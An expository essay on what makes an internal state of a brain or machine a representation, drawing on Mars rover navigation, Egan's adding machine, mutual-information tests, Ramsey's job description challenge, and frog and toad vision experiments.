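# What the Variables of a Cognitive Model Represent, and When They Represent Nothing

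## What does it mean for a variable to represent something?

A mental representation is a state inside a person, an animal or a machine that stands for something else, usually something in the outside world. Psychologists and neuroscientists explain much behaviour by positing such states. On the usual account, a rat finds its way back to food because cells in its hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation and memory, represent where the rat is. People who study artificial neural networks have adopted the same vocabulary. But the philosopher Nicholas Shea admits in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that there is no agreed answer to what gives an internal state its meaning. A useful first example is a machine whose builders have documented how it works.

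NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004, each kept an estimate of their own position in onboard memory. *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, by Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, describes the estimate's causes and effects. Eight times a second during a drive, the software updated the stored coordinates from how far the wheels had turned and the rover's tilt and heading. On steep or sandy ground, a slower program called Visual Odometry could correct the result by comparing camera images from before and after a short move. Drivers on Earth could mark keep-out zones around hazards, and the drive commands halted the rover if its stored position was too close to one.

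An engineer could trace every step in voltages, from the wheel sensors changing some bits to those bits changing whether the motors run. Saying that the stored coordinates represent the rover's position adds that they are right if the rover is where they place it and wrong otherwise.

On its 446th Martian day, Opportunity drove into a sand ripple now called Purgatory without a camera check running. Its wheels turned enough to cover 50 metres of open ground, but its tracks were only 2 metres long. A position estimate based on wheel turns would have been wrong by about 48 metres, even though the memory and arithmetic were working as designed. NASA/JPL's *Slow Progress in Dune (Right Rear Wheel)* (2005) reports that in eight of the later drives to free the rover, it moved 26 centimetres while its wheels turned enough to cover 46 metres, a slip of more than 99 per cent. By then the camera check,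 Visual Odometry, was correcting the estimate with an average error of about 2 millimetres or less per update, so the stored position was nearly right despite the slip.

Scientists want this extra condition because it lets them explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation, as Shea's scheme does. On a slope of loose sand near a rock called Wopmay, Opportunity cut short several drives because its corrected position was too close to the rock. Stopping was right because that position was accurate. Errors also spread predictably, from earlier steps to later ones. A wrong position spoils the later comparison with the keep-out zones but doesn't affect the earlier wheel count, which at Purgatory accurately measured how much the wheels had turned.

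None of this gives content causal power of its own. Shea grants that a complete causal explanation that never mentions meaning is always possible in principle, and gives the example of Moniac, a computer that models the British economy with water in tanks. The water levels stand for national income, taxes and imports, but only the plumbing and gravity determine how the water moves.

### Vehicle and content

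Philosophers therefore distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. Frances Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* defines the vehicle as the physically realised state or structure that does the representing. The vehicle alone has causal effects. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it fixes the condition under which the vehicle is accurate. In the rover, the vehicle is a pattern of electrical charge in memory, and the content is, roughly, that the rover is at such-and-such coordinates. A vehicle misrepresents when it occurs and its accuracy condition is not met.

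Many philosophers think the possibility of error distinguishes representation from mere correlation. Tree rings correlate with a tree's age and smoke correlates with fire, but neither can be mistaken. *How to think about mental content* (Egan, 2014) cites Fred Dretske's view that a system gets something right, in the sense that matters for meaning, only if it could also have got it wrong.

A vehicle can be made up of many components. In a brain, it might be a pattern of firing across thousands of cells. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses Shea's suggestion that it could be a set of points in the space of possible states of a group of neurons. A vehicle's physical shape does not determine what it means. The letters "barn" mean a farm building in English and a child in Swedish. Similarly, Shea notes that one pattern of firing may stand for a place or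 a past episode, depending on how the brain processes it.

### Two things called a model

Scientists use the word "model" both for their own description of an agent and for something inside the agent, which causes confusion. The variables in a scientist's model represent states of the agent, and those states may or may not represent anything themselves.

The rovers give an example of each. Before and during the mission, engineers drove a test rover through sand on Earth and drew up tables of how far it would slip on slopes of different steepness. The tables predicted Opportunity's slip remarkably well on pure sand inside its landing crater. The slip variable in the tables represents a state of the rover. The slipping itself is a wheel losing its grip and represents nothing. The stored position is also part of the rover, but it represents where the rover is.

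In the chapter *Interpretational Semantics*, Robert Cummins contrasts planets, which stay in their orbits without computing them, with missiles that compute their trajectories. Equations of motion may predict both very well, so accurate predictions cannot show which of them internally represents its path.

The standards of success differ too. A scientist's variable represents its target to the extent that the model fits the data, and Cummins points out that this comes in degrees and depends on which target one has in mind. Suppose a psychologist models a rat's choices in a maze using a variable named "expected reward". A good fit is some evidence that a state of the rat varies with the variable, but the fit alone does not establish that this state represents the food in the maze.

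Researchers disagree about which sense applies to the free energy principle, a mathematical theory that describes living things as working to stay within a limited range of viable states. In *Living models or life modelled?*, van Es (2020) argues for treating the theory's models as tools that scientists use, rather than as models that organisms themselves use. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) defends the theory against the charge of mistaking the map for the territory, but grants that someone applying it could make that mistake.

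### The adding machine

Egan's simplest example of a representational reading is a machine that adds. When given 2 and 3, it goes into a state that stands for 5. The machine operates on physical states, since numbers are not physical things, and two mappings connect those states with numbers.

Egan calls the lower mapping, which sorts physical states into symbols, the realization function. Suppose the machine is electronic and works in binary, with wires that carry 0 to 5 volts. The mapping might count every voltage below 1 volt as the symbol 0 and every voltage above 4 volts as the symbol 1. Many slightly different electrical states then count as the same symbol, and this grouping is good because the circuit responds alike to all the states in a group. The result is a set of vehicles, including the strings 10, 11 and 101.

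The upper mapping, the interpretation function, takes each symbol to a number: 10 to 2, 11 to 3, and 101 to 5. Write I for this mapping. The machine adds if, whenever states that realise the symbols *a* and *b* cause a state that realises the symbol *c*,

I(*c*) = I(*a*) + I(*b*).

Here 10 and 11 cause 101, which matches 2 + 3 = 5. If a loose connection once drops the last carry, 10 and 11 cause 001 instead. Under the interpretation, this output means that 2 + 3 = 1, which is an error. It is an error only under the interpretation, because without one the circuit just has a loose connection.

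Egan takes the idea from Cummins, who compared it to London's Tower Bridge. The machine's physical transitions run along the lower span, addition runs along the upper one, and interpretation connects the two. Cummins also considers a machine with mislabelled buttons and crossed display wires. The figure "5" would still mean five to a person reading it, but it would no longer mean five in the machine. To work out what did mean five in the machine, we would have to find an interpretation under which going from button presses to display counts as addition.

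More than one interpretation may pass this test. If we read each symbol as a power of two, so that 10 stands for 4, 11 for 8 and 101 for 32, the same circuit multiplies, since 4 × 8 = 32, and this holds for every pair of inputs. As Egan points out, mappings are easy to find, so many philosophers have looked for a stronger relation between a vehicle and what it represents.

The same two steps apply whenever someone interprets a system as representing something. For the rover, the lower mapping groups electrical charges into stored numbers, and the upper one maps those numbers to places on Mars. In Egan's version of a brain that adds (*Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, 2026), the physical states are populations of neurons firing, and the upper mapping takes them to addends and sums.

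### The status question and the content question

Each mapping needs a justification. For the lower mapping, we have to explain why these states count as representational vehicles at all (the status question). For the upper mapping, we have to explain why they have these contents and not others (the content question).

The example of a rifle shows why the status question matters. The trigger releases the firing pin, the pin ignites the primer, and the bullet leaves the barrel. Because the pin moves reliably when the trigger does, and its movement reliably leads to a shot, one could read that movement as meaning "the trigger has moved; fire". Shea, who borrows the case from the philosopher William Ramsey, objects that this reading only repeats the mechanical explanation step by step and adds nothing to it. He thinks content is more useful for explanation when many different inputs can lead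 to one internal state, and that state can guide many different movements towards the same result.

Even when everyone accepts that a state is a representation, it can be unclear what it represents. If the rover's stored position at Purgatory represented where the rover was, it was wrong by tens of metres, but if it represented where the wheels would have taken the rover on firm ground, it was right. The voltages are the same on either reading, so we have to settle what the stored position represents before we can say whether there was an error.

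An infant's brain is a harder case than the rover, because it has no designers who could explain what they meant a variable to track. Psychologists disagree over whether infants represent what other people believe or only keep track of how those people behave. Neuroscientists similarly disagree over whether mirror neurons, cells that respond both when an animal acts and when it watches another act, represent the other's goal or only the pattern of movement. Shea observes that people on both sides of such disputes may agree about what the system responds to and how it behaves, but still disagree about what it represents.

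Shea does not keep the two questions apart, because he wants a single account that explains both why a state is a representation and why it has the content it has. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, doubt that any one definition of representation would satisfy all of them. They use "internal state" as a neutral term for anything one can measure inside a system before deciding whether it represents something.

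### Neural networks, activations and probes

The same two questions arise for artificial neural networks. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the total, and sends the result to the next layer. Training gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs are close to what its trainers want. Usually nobody assigns a meaning to the units between the input and the output.

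An activation is the number a unit produces for a particular input. A layer of a thousand units produces a thousand activations, which we can treat as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of many units. Shagrir notes in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that Egan allows for vehicles in neural networks as well as in digital computers, so Egan's scheme extends to such systems.

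Usage in machine learning is looser. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes call any pattern of activations a "representation", whether or not it has a clear job of encoding anything. "Feature" is more confusing, because it can refer either to the vehicle (a direction inside the network) or to the content (the thing in the picture, such as a curve, that the direction supposedly encodes).

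A linear probe is a small decoder that a researcher trains separately to read a chosen feature of the input from a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a probe for cats reads three activations, 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, with weights of 1, 2 and 0 and a threshold of 2. The total is 0.2 + 3.0 + 0 = 3.2, which exceeds the threshold, so the probe classifies the input as a cat. The probe is not part of the network, and the network may not use the feature that the probe reads.

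## Is it enough that a variable carries information about a feature?

Carrying information about a feature is not enough for a variable to represent it. A probe that picks out cats from a network's activations shows that the activations carry information about cats. But saying that a variable represents whatever it carries information about makes representation far too common, and often picks the wrong thing as what the variable represents. The idea does have advantages, since anyone with enough measurements can test it and it needs no interpreter inside the system. Much of neuroscience already works this way. As Shea points out, researchers have long looked for correlations between a neuron's firing rate and particular stimuli, such as an edge at one place in the visual field.

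### Correlation and mutual information

Suppose a guard looks into a greenhouse every night, and an intruder is inside on half of the nights. One state of the guard's brain, the alarm state, occurs with probability 0.9 when there is an intruder and 0.2 when there isn't, perhaps because a coat stand sometimes looks like a person. The alarm state occurs with an intruder present on 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all nights and without one on 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, for a total of 0.55. So the probability of an intruder, given the alarm state, is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.82. When the alarm state doesn't occur, the probability is 0.05 / 0.45, or about 0.11.

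Under Shea's definition, an item *a* being in state F carries correlational information about an item *b* being in state G if and only if

P(G*b* | F*a*) ≠ P(G*b*).

The left side is the probability that *b* is in state G given that *a* is in state F. Here it is 0.82 and the right side is 0.5, so the alarm state carries correlational information about the intruder.

This definition concerns one pair of states at a time and does not measure how much information there is. For that, Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, which he defines as

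I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value. We calculate it in bits by multiplying the probability of each value by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adding up the results and reversing the sign. H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once we know Y. Let X be whether there is an intruder and Y whether the guard is in the alarm state. An intruder is as likely as not, so H(X) is 1 bit. After an alarm the remaining entropy is about 0.68 bits, and after no alarm about 0.50 bits. Weighting these by the probabilities of an alarm and no alarm, 0.55 and 0.45, gives about 0.60 bits, so the alarm state carries about 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 bits about the intruder.

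Mutual information is symmetric, as Yetman notes, so the intruder's presence also carries 0.40 bits of information about the guard's brain. Nobody would say that the intruder represents the guard's brain. If carrying information were enough for representation, causes and their effects would always represent each other.

Shea considers only correlations that an organism could exploit. On his account, one state must raise the probability of the other throughout some region, or lower it throughout, for a single reason. The link between tree rings and age qualifies. Someone who has learned it from young trees can count forty-two rings for the first time and correctly infer an age of forty-two years. But suppose a certain shade of green is a sign of harmful bacteria in meat and, for a different reason, of a toxin in some leaves. Someone who falls ill from eating the meat might avoid everything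 of that colour, including the leaves. They would be right to avoid the leaves, but only by accident, because what they learned from the meat depends on a connection that doesn't hold in plants.

Even so, Shea calls the definition "extremely liberal", because a region can be very small and one state can carry exploitable information about many things. Requiring a minimum number of bits would not help. He points out that even a very weak correlation with predators may be worth acting on, because being eaten is so harmful.

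### Why the best correlate tends to be the nearest cause

If we repair the account by saying that a variable represents the feature it correlates with best, some false alarms no longer count as errors in perception. Suppose the guard's alarm state occurs exactly when a human silhouette is in view, whether a person or a coat stand casts it. The alarm state then carries about 0.99 bits of information about the silhouette, which is all of its entropy and more than twice what it carries about the intruder. Under this rule it represents the silhouette, so a guard who raises the alarm over a coat stand has perceived correctly, because a silhouette was there.

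The trouble is general, and it follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose that an intruder X affects the silhouette Y, which affects the brain state Z, and that X has no other route to Z. Let I(Z;Y|X) be the information that Z carries about Y once we already know X. We can count the information that Z carries about X and Y together in either order:

I(Z;X) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y).

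Once we know about the silhouette, the brain state gives no further information about the intruder, so the last term is zero. The second term cannot be negative, so I(Z;Y) is at least as large as I(Z;X). In the guard's case, I(Z;Y) is 0.993 bits and I(Z;X) is 0.397 bits. The difference of 0.596 bits is the information the alarm state carries about the silhouette after we learn whether anyone was there.

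The alarm state need not copy the silhouette perfectly to carry more information about it than about the intruder. If it matches the silhouette only 95 per cent of the time, both when a silhouette is present and when it is absent, it carries about 0.71 bits about the silhouette and 0.31 about the intruder. The silhouette reaches the brain through a pattern on the retina and then activity in the optic nerve, and along a single chain each later step correlates with the alarm state at least as well as the one before. The best correlate is the alarm state itself, so the rule, taken strictly, would have each variable represent its own immediate cause, or itself.

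When a system combines several sources, its state can carry more information about a distal feature than about any single proximal one. Suppose the guard relies on a shape, a sound and a smell, each of which correctly indicates 80 per cent of the time whether an intruder is present, with independent errors. If the alarm state follows the majority, it carries about 0.52 bits about the intruder and only about 0.37 about any one cue. But the condition "at least two of the three cues are present" is also proximal, and the alarm state carries a full bit about it.

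Shea describes the same pattern in a toy robot that travels along a line to a power source. One of its internal variables correlates with the robot's position, but also with the activity of the sensors that feed the variable. If a lamp lights the workbench from one side, the variable correlates with brightness too. Shea sets these other correlations aside because they explain less directly how the robot reaches the power source. That judgement depends on the robot's task as well as on the correlations themselves.

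### Armstrong's test across environments

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong turned the informational idea into an explicit test in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*. By his test, an internal variable is a symbol for an outside variable within a given set of environments if and only if knowing the internal variable lets one predict the outside one well in those environments. High mutual information or low conditional entropy would show this. He was responding to an old dispute over whether a thermostat has beliefs about temperature. He thinks people who deny that it does are noticing that its variable correlates poorly with temperature outside ordinary conditions, such as when someone leaves its thermometer in the sun.

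The set of environments matters because correlations that hold in one set can break in another. If someone trains a neural network on pictures of black cats and white dogs, its output predicts "black" and "cat" equally well. Armstrong thinks there is no fact about which of the two the output stands for in those environments, since all the cats in them are black and all the black animals are cats. A white cat or a black dog would separate the two features.

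The guard and the greenhouse come from his later post *Syntax vs semantics alarm better example than thermostat*, which compares five detectors. The simplest is a door alarm, which the wind can set off and an intruder can avoid by climbing through a window. A heat camera works in more situations, although a bear might trigger it and someone could paint over its lens. A human guard is much harder to fool, a rich person who devotes all their time to catching intruders is harder still, and a superintelligent robot with the same aim is the hardest. Armstrong ranks the detectors by the range of environments in which each one's internal variable tracks intruders. A lower-ranked detector can still catch an intruder that a higher-ranked one misses, as when a burglar paints over the camera lens and then sets off the alarm by walking in through the door. He adds that because even a superintelligence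 is a computable system, there must be some absurdly contrived environments where it fails and simpler detectors succeed.

This makes representation a matter of degree, and gives experimenters a way to investigate disagreements about whether a system "really" represents intruders. But it still tends to favour a variable's nearest cause over more distant ones. Armstrong notes that the door alarm correlates much better with whether its own circuit is intact than with intruders, and concludes that if its variable means anything, it means something closer to the state of the circuit. By the data-processing inequality, the same reasoning would make the guard's alarm state mean something closer to a pattern on the retina. Testing in more environments usually makes this problem worse. In a laboratory, the thermostat's variable predicts both the temperature and the current in its input wire almost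 perfectly. When the tests include misplaced thermometers and swapped wires, it still predicts the current but not the temperature.

Armstrong himself also limits the test, because one can almost always construct an outside variable that correlates with a given internal variable. For the guard, one could define a condition that holds if there is an intruder in plain sight, a convincing mannequin, a gas that causes delusions, or anything else that would trigger the alarm state. One could even use a waterfall near the greenhouse. One could list every detailed state of the water that occurs while the guard is in the alarm state, and define the outside variable as the waterfall's being in one of those states. The match is excellent, but only because the list was compiled to fit the alarm state. Armstrong, who credits the waterfall argument to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, proposes penalising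 complex definitions and choosing outside variables that make sense without reference to the internal variable under test. Shea's requirement of a single reason also excludes the waterfall, because nothing would make the list match the alarm state on the following night.

The choice of internal variable needs a similar restriction. With access to everything a person's senses take in, a superintelligence could calculate the temperature far more accurately than the person's own sense of being hot or cold does. Its estimate would be a function of the person's internal state and would correlate with temperature better than any variable the person has. So Armstrong recommends choosing internal variables on grounds other than correlation, for example by using the named variables in a program, or the parts of a brain that become active when someone asks "Are you feeling hot?" The choice can still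 be unclear. For example, if a person has an accurate gut feeling about whom to trust but barely consults it, their variable for trustworthiness could be either that feeling or their less accurate conscious judgement.

The test can still check a pairing of variable and feature that someone has proposed for other reasons. It stops working if a researcher searches for the pairing with the highest score. Armstrong still maintains, in *Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, that connecting symbols to the world is a practical problem that algorithms need to solve empirically, at least to some extent.

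### Useful, usable and used

None of these measures reflects what the system does with the variable. Baker and colleagues distinguish four aspects of an internal state that people often confuse. The state may carry information. The information may be useful, meaning that it bears on the system's goals. It may be in a usable format, so that later processing could read it. And the system may actually use it, so that the state affects what happens next.

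How useful information is and how easy it is to read are separate matters. A rat in a maze may have a brain state that carries detailed, easily readable information about the texture of the walls. This doesn't help the rat find the food, although it would help if the rat were looking for a place to climb out. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which objects are in view, which is useful for almost everything an animal does but takes a great deal of further processing to extract. Information can also be both useful and easy to read, and still have no effect on behaviour.

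Baker and colleagues use these aspects to build three levels, each a conception of representation that suits a different kind of research. They do not regard the later levels as more correct.

On the most permissive conception, "Representations as Information", any state that depends statistically on something represents it, as long as the dependence is not spurious. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The conception works well for a computer scientist who wants to know how compactly a network layer encodes an image without first settling whether the layer truly represents anything. It has trouble accounting for error. People who put on prism glasses that flip the image at first reach to the wrong side of things, and a natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But flipping an image destroys no information, so on this conception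 their brain states represent locations as well as anyone's. The conception also doesn't settle what a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of visual texture. Imagined scenes are also difficult to explain, because there may be nothing present for the state to correlate with.

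Researchers who work with "Representations as Usable" also require that the information be relevant to the system's goals, or easy to read, or both. Their standard tool is a linear decoder, like the cat probe. This conception explains what successive processing stages achieve. By the data-processing inequality, later stages of the visual system cannot contain more information about an object than the retina sends them, but they can put it into a form that a simple decoder can read. Claims at this level could turn out false. An example is the claim that a simple decoder reading activity in the fusiform face area, a region of the visual cortex, can tell faces from other things but cannot tell whose face it is. This conception also allows a representation to be mistaken. If the region's function is to detect people, then its response to an electrical socket that looks like a face is an error.

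The usable conception is weakest at that "if", because the researcher supplies the task. The researcher also chooses the decoder, which affects what counts as usable. Anyone with the key can read an encrypted file, and a person's brain can evidently extract objects from the output of their retina, even though a linear decoder can't. Above all, as with the cat probe, the system may not use what the decoder reads. Experiments have found information that can be decoded from brains but has no effect on behaviour.

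Researchers need causal evidence to claim that a system has "Representations as Used". When someone watches a field of moving dots, many of their brain states may carry information about directions of motion, but only some of these affect their judgement of the overall direction. Part of the evidence that the visual area MT represents motion is that intervening there changes monkeys' judgements. Electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area makes people see something face-like, and damage to it impairs their recognition of faces while sparing other visual abilities. This conception also allows a better diagnosis of the prism glasses case. The information about an object's location is intact and perhaps even easy to read, but the person's brain turns it into the wrong movement, which Baker and colleagues call misuse.

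Causal evidence is also limited, because interventions on brains often affect whole regions at once, and finding that a state affects behaviour does not show what the state represents. For example, biologists have known for decades that a part of the frog's brain, the optic tectum, responds to small dark moving spots and controls the frog's strikes at prey, but they still disagree about what its activity represents and in what format.

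### Ramsey's job description challenge

William Ramsey doubts that even a causal role is enough. In *Demands on a representational theory* (Ramsey, 2007), he argues that anyone who claims a physical system contains representations must explain, in physical or computational terms, what some of its states do that makes them function as representations. He calls this the job description challenge.

Ramsey compares this with a biologist who claims that a structure in an organism is a pump but, when asked how it works as one, explains only that it absorbs a chemical. That may be a good account of the structure, but it describes something that works like a sponge. Similarly, Ramsey argues that a scientist who calls an internal state a representation but describes only a causal relay has given a non-representational theory under the wrong name. He fears "pan-representationalism", in which representations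 are found everywhere and the claim that minds have them becomes trivial.

General definitions of representation tend to include too much. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed that X designates Y for a process if, when the process takes X as input, its behaviour depends on Y. Ramsey objects that his digestion's response to a beer depends on what he has already eaten, so by Newell's definition the beer designates his last meal. One could avoid such disputes by stipulation, and the psychologist Herbert Roitblat came close when he defined a representation as any internal change that experience causes. Ramsey replies that a theorist could equally call viruses representations and claim to have a representational theory of disease, though the viruses would explain much about disease without representing anything.

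The challenge is part of the status question, which Ramsey separates from the content question. A compass needle indicates magnetic north because its position depends on magnetic north. Someone could fully understand that dependence without knowing how people use a compass to navigate. The example is limited because a compass needs a thinking person to read it, and a theory that put such a reader inside the head would assume the abilities it is meant to explain.

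*Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) carefully explains how Ramsey applies the challenge to what he calls receptors, states whose supposed job is to respond reliably to something. The metal strip in a thermostat bends when the room warms up. The infrared sensor in an automatic tap responds to hands, but it does the same job as an ordinary tap's handle, which is to turn the water on. Ramsey thinks the "feature detectors" of neuroscience, cells that respond to edges or faces or insects, are no different in principle. *Representation Re-construed* recounts that, by the standard Ramsey rejects, smoke would represent fire and a gun's firing pin would represent whether the trigger is depressed. It accepts that these results are absurd, but questions whether Ramsey has fairly described what cognitive scientists mean when they call a receptor a representation.

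Dretske tried to exclude such cases by arguing that a state represents a condition only if evolution or learning gave the state its role in the system because the state depends on that condition. Ramsey responds with the example of someone who plants a tree where its shadow will fall on a bench in the afternoon. The shadow does its job because it depends on the position of the sun, but its job is to keep people cool. It would have a representational job only if someone used it as a sundial.

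Morgan finds this unconvincing for two reasons. First, it shows at most that meeting Dretske's conditions is not sufficient. Fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and, like shade, help them stay cool, but these neurons may also inform the fly about where the heat is. Second, Dretske required that success depend on the very thing the state indicates. A frog that snaps at an insect succeeds only if an insect is there, whereas a person sitting in the shade is not adjusting their behaviour to the position of the sun.

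Morgan also objects to Ramsey's treatment of the states he does accept as representations. Ramsey counts an internal map or model as a genuine representation because the relations among its parts match relations among the things it stands for. One of his examples is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, which steers the car along an S-shaped road. But the strip in a thermostat bends further the hotter it gets, so the relations among its positions also match relations among temperatures, and the strip controls the heating. If the groove is a model of the road, it is hard to see why the strip is not a model of the temperature. Ramsey would need some further difference between them, and he admits that deciding what functions as a representation finally requires a judgement call. His challenge is still useful against anyone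 who has measured a correlation and stopped there, but it is a less reliable guide to which systems fail to represent.

### Conditions that mention use

Yetman wants an account strict enough to avoid Ramsey's worry about triviality. He proposes that an internal state R of a system S represents a feature *z* if it meets four conditions together:

- Information: R carries information about *z*, so that their mutual information is above zero.
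- Exploitability: S can make use of that information.
- Behaviour: using it enables S to behave robustly in relation to *z*.
- Role: R has a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

He proposes that these conditions are jointly sufficient but takes no position on whether each is necessary. Behaviour is robust if minor changes in the surroundings, including ones that never happen, would not disrupt it.

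His own example is a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets. Its owner exploits this information when navigating with the map, but not when using it to soak up spilled milk. Navigating with the map lets the owner get around from many starting points, and the map is one of the causes of the turns they take. The map also carries information about the ink that was available where it was printed, but it does not represent the ink supply, because nothing the owner does has to do with ink supplies. The last two conditions therefore exclude the ink supply, which a test based on mutual information alone would have included.

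A heart rate carries information about excitement, and it affects behaviour in many ways by changing how much blood reaches the muscles. But those effects don't depend on anything in the body treating the heart rate as a sign of excitement. Yetman requires that behaviour vary with the state in a way that is relevant to its supposed content, so the effect on blood flow is not enough on its own. If someone notices that their heart is racing, infers that they are nervous and decides to postpone a difficult conversation, the heart rate begins to play a role like the map's. Whether a heart rate meets this requirement therefore depends on the behaviour we want to explain.

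The rifle's firing pin is a harder test, and Yetman's conditions do not clearly exclude it. The pin's movement carries information about the trigger. The rifle's response varies with the pin as expected, since releasing the pin by other means fires the rifle just as pulling the trigger would. The pin is part of the mechanism, and a well-made rifle is robust in the sense of tolerating minor changes, because it fires in rain or sunshine, pointing up or down. To exclude the pin, one has to appeal to Yetman's reason for wanting robustness. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes, and crediting it with representations of its goal and surroundings lets us explain all of its successes together instead of giving a separate physical explanation for each. The pin has no such variety of cases to bring together, as Shea's objection to it already implied. But variety comes in degrees, so there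 may be no sharp line between a firing pin and a squirrel.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed similar criteria in 2023 for language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. As Yetman reports them, a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, if the pattern carries information about that property, the model uses this information to perform a particular task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property for some input. A linear probe provides evidence about the first criterion. Testing the second requires intervening on the model. The pattern for nouns would meet the third if, for instance, it could occur in response to a verb.

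Yetman agrees with most of this but not with tying representation to a single task. If someone has a map of Toronto, that should help explain how they get between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. If a network represents nouns only relative to one task, that can't explain what it does in another. He grants that the restriction is reasonable for Harding's purpose, since any experiment must measure activations during some particular task.

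Yetman also rejects her requirement that misrepresentation be possible, along with the idea behind it, which Shea shares, that whether a representation is correct explains whether behaviour succeeds. Someone who holds the map of Toronto the wrong way round, with its compass rose pointing opposite to a real compass, will get lost as reliably as a careful reader arrives. It would be odd to say that only the careful reader has a map. An inaccurate map can also lead to success. If a map shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, a driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect one. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing without the procedure that uses them, and that a test for representation should require only robust behaviour.

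This shows that a good representation does not guarantee success, which Shea need not deny. It is less clear that an account of representation can leave out success altogether. We know that the upside-down map is a map of Toronto because cartographers made it as one and its readers share their conventions, but an internal state has no cartographer to settle what it represents. If an animal had always used some pattern of brain activity "the wrong way round", and had always got lost, it would be hard to say why the pattern is an accurate map that the animal misreads, rather than an inaccurate map that it reads properly, or no map at all. Past success is one of the few things that could decide between these. On Shea's account, success during past evolution or learning helps to fix the content, so an animal can fail now and still have the representation.

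Yetman's conditions also start from a feature that someone has already named, and more than one feature may satisfy them. The guard's alarm state carries information about intruders, the guard can act on it, acting on it enables a robust response to intruders, and the state is part of the mechanism. All of this remains true if we replace "intruders" with "human silhouettes". A guard who runs to the greenhouse when a person casts the silhouette will also run there when a coat stand does. Yetman accepts this kind of openness when he argues that language models have representations but remains neutral on whether these are about features of text or the wider world.

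## Which of several correlated features does a variable represent?

Philosophers have argued over this question mainly using the example of the frog. When something small and dark moves past, a frog flicks out its tongue, and some state of its brain, R, links the sight to the strike. R carries information about flies, food, small dark moving things and patterns of light on the retina, and the frog acts on it. Yetman's conditions don't distinguish between these four, so we need another reason to prefer one.

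### What the frog's eye responds to

Physiologists had mostly tested the frog's eye with small spots of light. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, also used things that a frog would eat or flee from. They kept each frog still, facing the inside of an aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, and used magnets to slide objects over that surface. They recorded with an electrode from single fibres of the optic nerve, or from their endings in the optic tectum.

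Nearly all the fibres fell into four groups. Some responded to any sharp edge, some only to moving edges and some to dimming. The rest, which the team called convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects with curved or pointed outlines. One such fibre might cover a patch of the visual field about 7 degrees wide. It did not respond when a dark square 8 degrees wide crossed the patch with a straight edge in front, but it responded well when a corner was in front. It responded most to objects about half as wide as the patch, and more to jerky movement than to smooth movement. Objects lighter than the background had almost no effect.

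In one test the team waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and a convexity detector did not respond. When they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, it responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, it stopped responding.

Lettvin and his team were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but the frogs could not move, so the experiment did not test whether the fibres' activity led to strikes. The team also held that a fibre measures whatever quality excites it most. By that rule, these fibres measure something like "small, dark and moving against the background", which describes many bugs but also a pellet on a string.

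### Worms and antiworms

Jörg-Peter Ewert's laboratory in Kassel measured both the behaviour and the nerve cells of the common toad. *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System* (Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim, 1978) compared the two. In the behavioural tests, a black shape moved across a white background 7 centimetres from the toad's eye. The shape began as a 2.5-millimetre square, and the experimenters lengthened it in steps up to ten times. Lengthening it along its direction of travel gave a "worm", and lengthening it across that direction gave an "antiworm". The experimenters counted how often each of 20 toads turned towards the shape in a minute.

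The toads clearly preferred worms. As an antiworm got longer, they turned towards it less and less. A worm and an antiworm of the same length are the same strip of black, so the toads were responding to how its shape related to its movement. To measure the preference, the team used

D = (R_W − R_A) / (R_W + R_A),

where R_W is the average response to the worm and R_A the average response to the matching antiworm. If a toad turned 30 times a minute towards the worm and 10 times towards the antiworm, D would be 20/40 = 0.5. A value of 1 means that the toad ignored the antiworm completely.

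The team then asked which cells respond to the bars as the toads do. For a class of cells in the tectum called T5(2), the correlation between the cells' firing and the toads' turning was 0.9 for both worms and antiworms. For the best class in the retina, it was 0.9 for worms and 0.8 for antiworms. That difference is small, and the study covered only 18 cells of one class and 10 of the other. Later recordings from freely moving toads, which Ewert summarises in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, are stronger evidence. When a worm appeared, a T5(2) cell fired faster and faster, and the toad turned just after the firing peaked. When an antiworm of the same size appeared, the cell fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. Damage to a neighbouring region that inhibits these cells abolished the difference between worms and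 antiworms in both the cells' firing and the toad's behaviour. Electrical stimulation of the layer that contains the T5(2) cells produced prey-catching with no prey in view.

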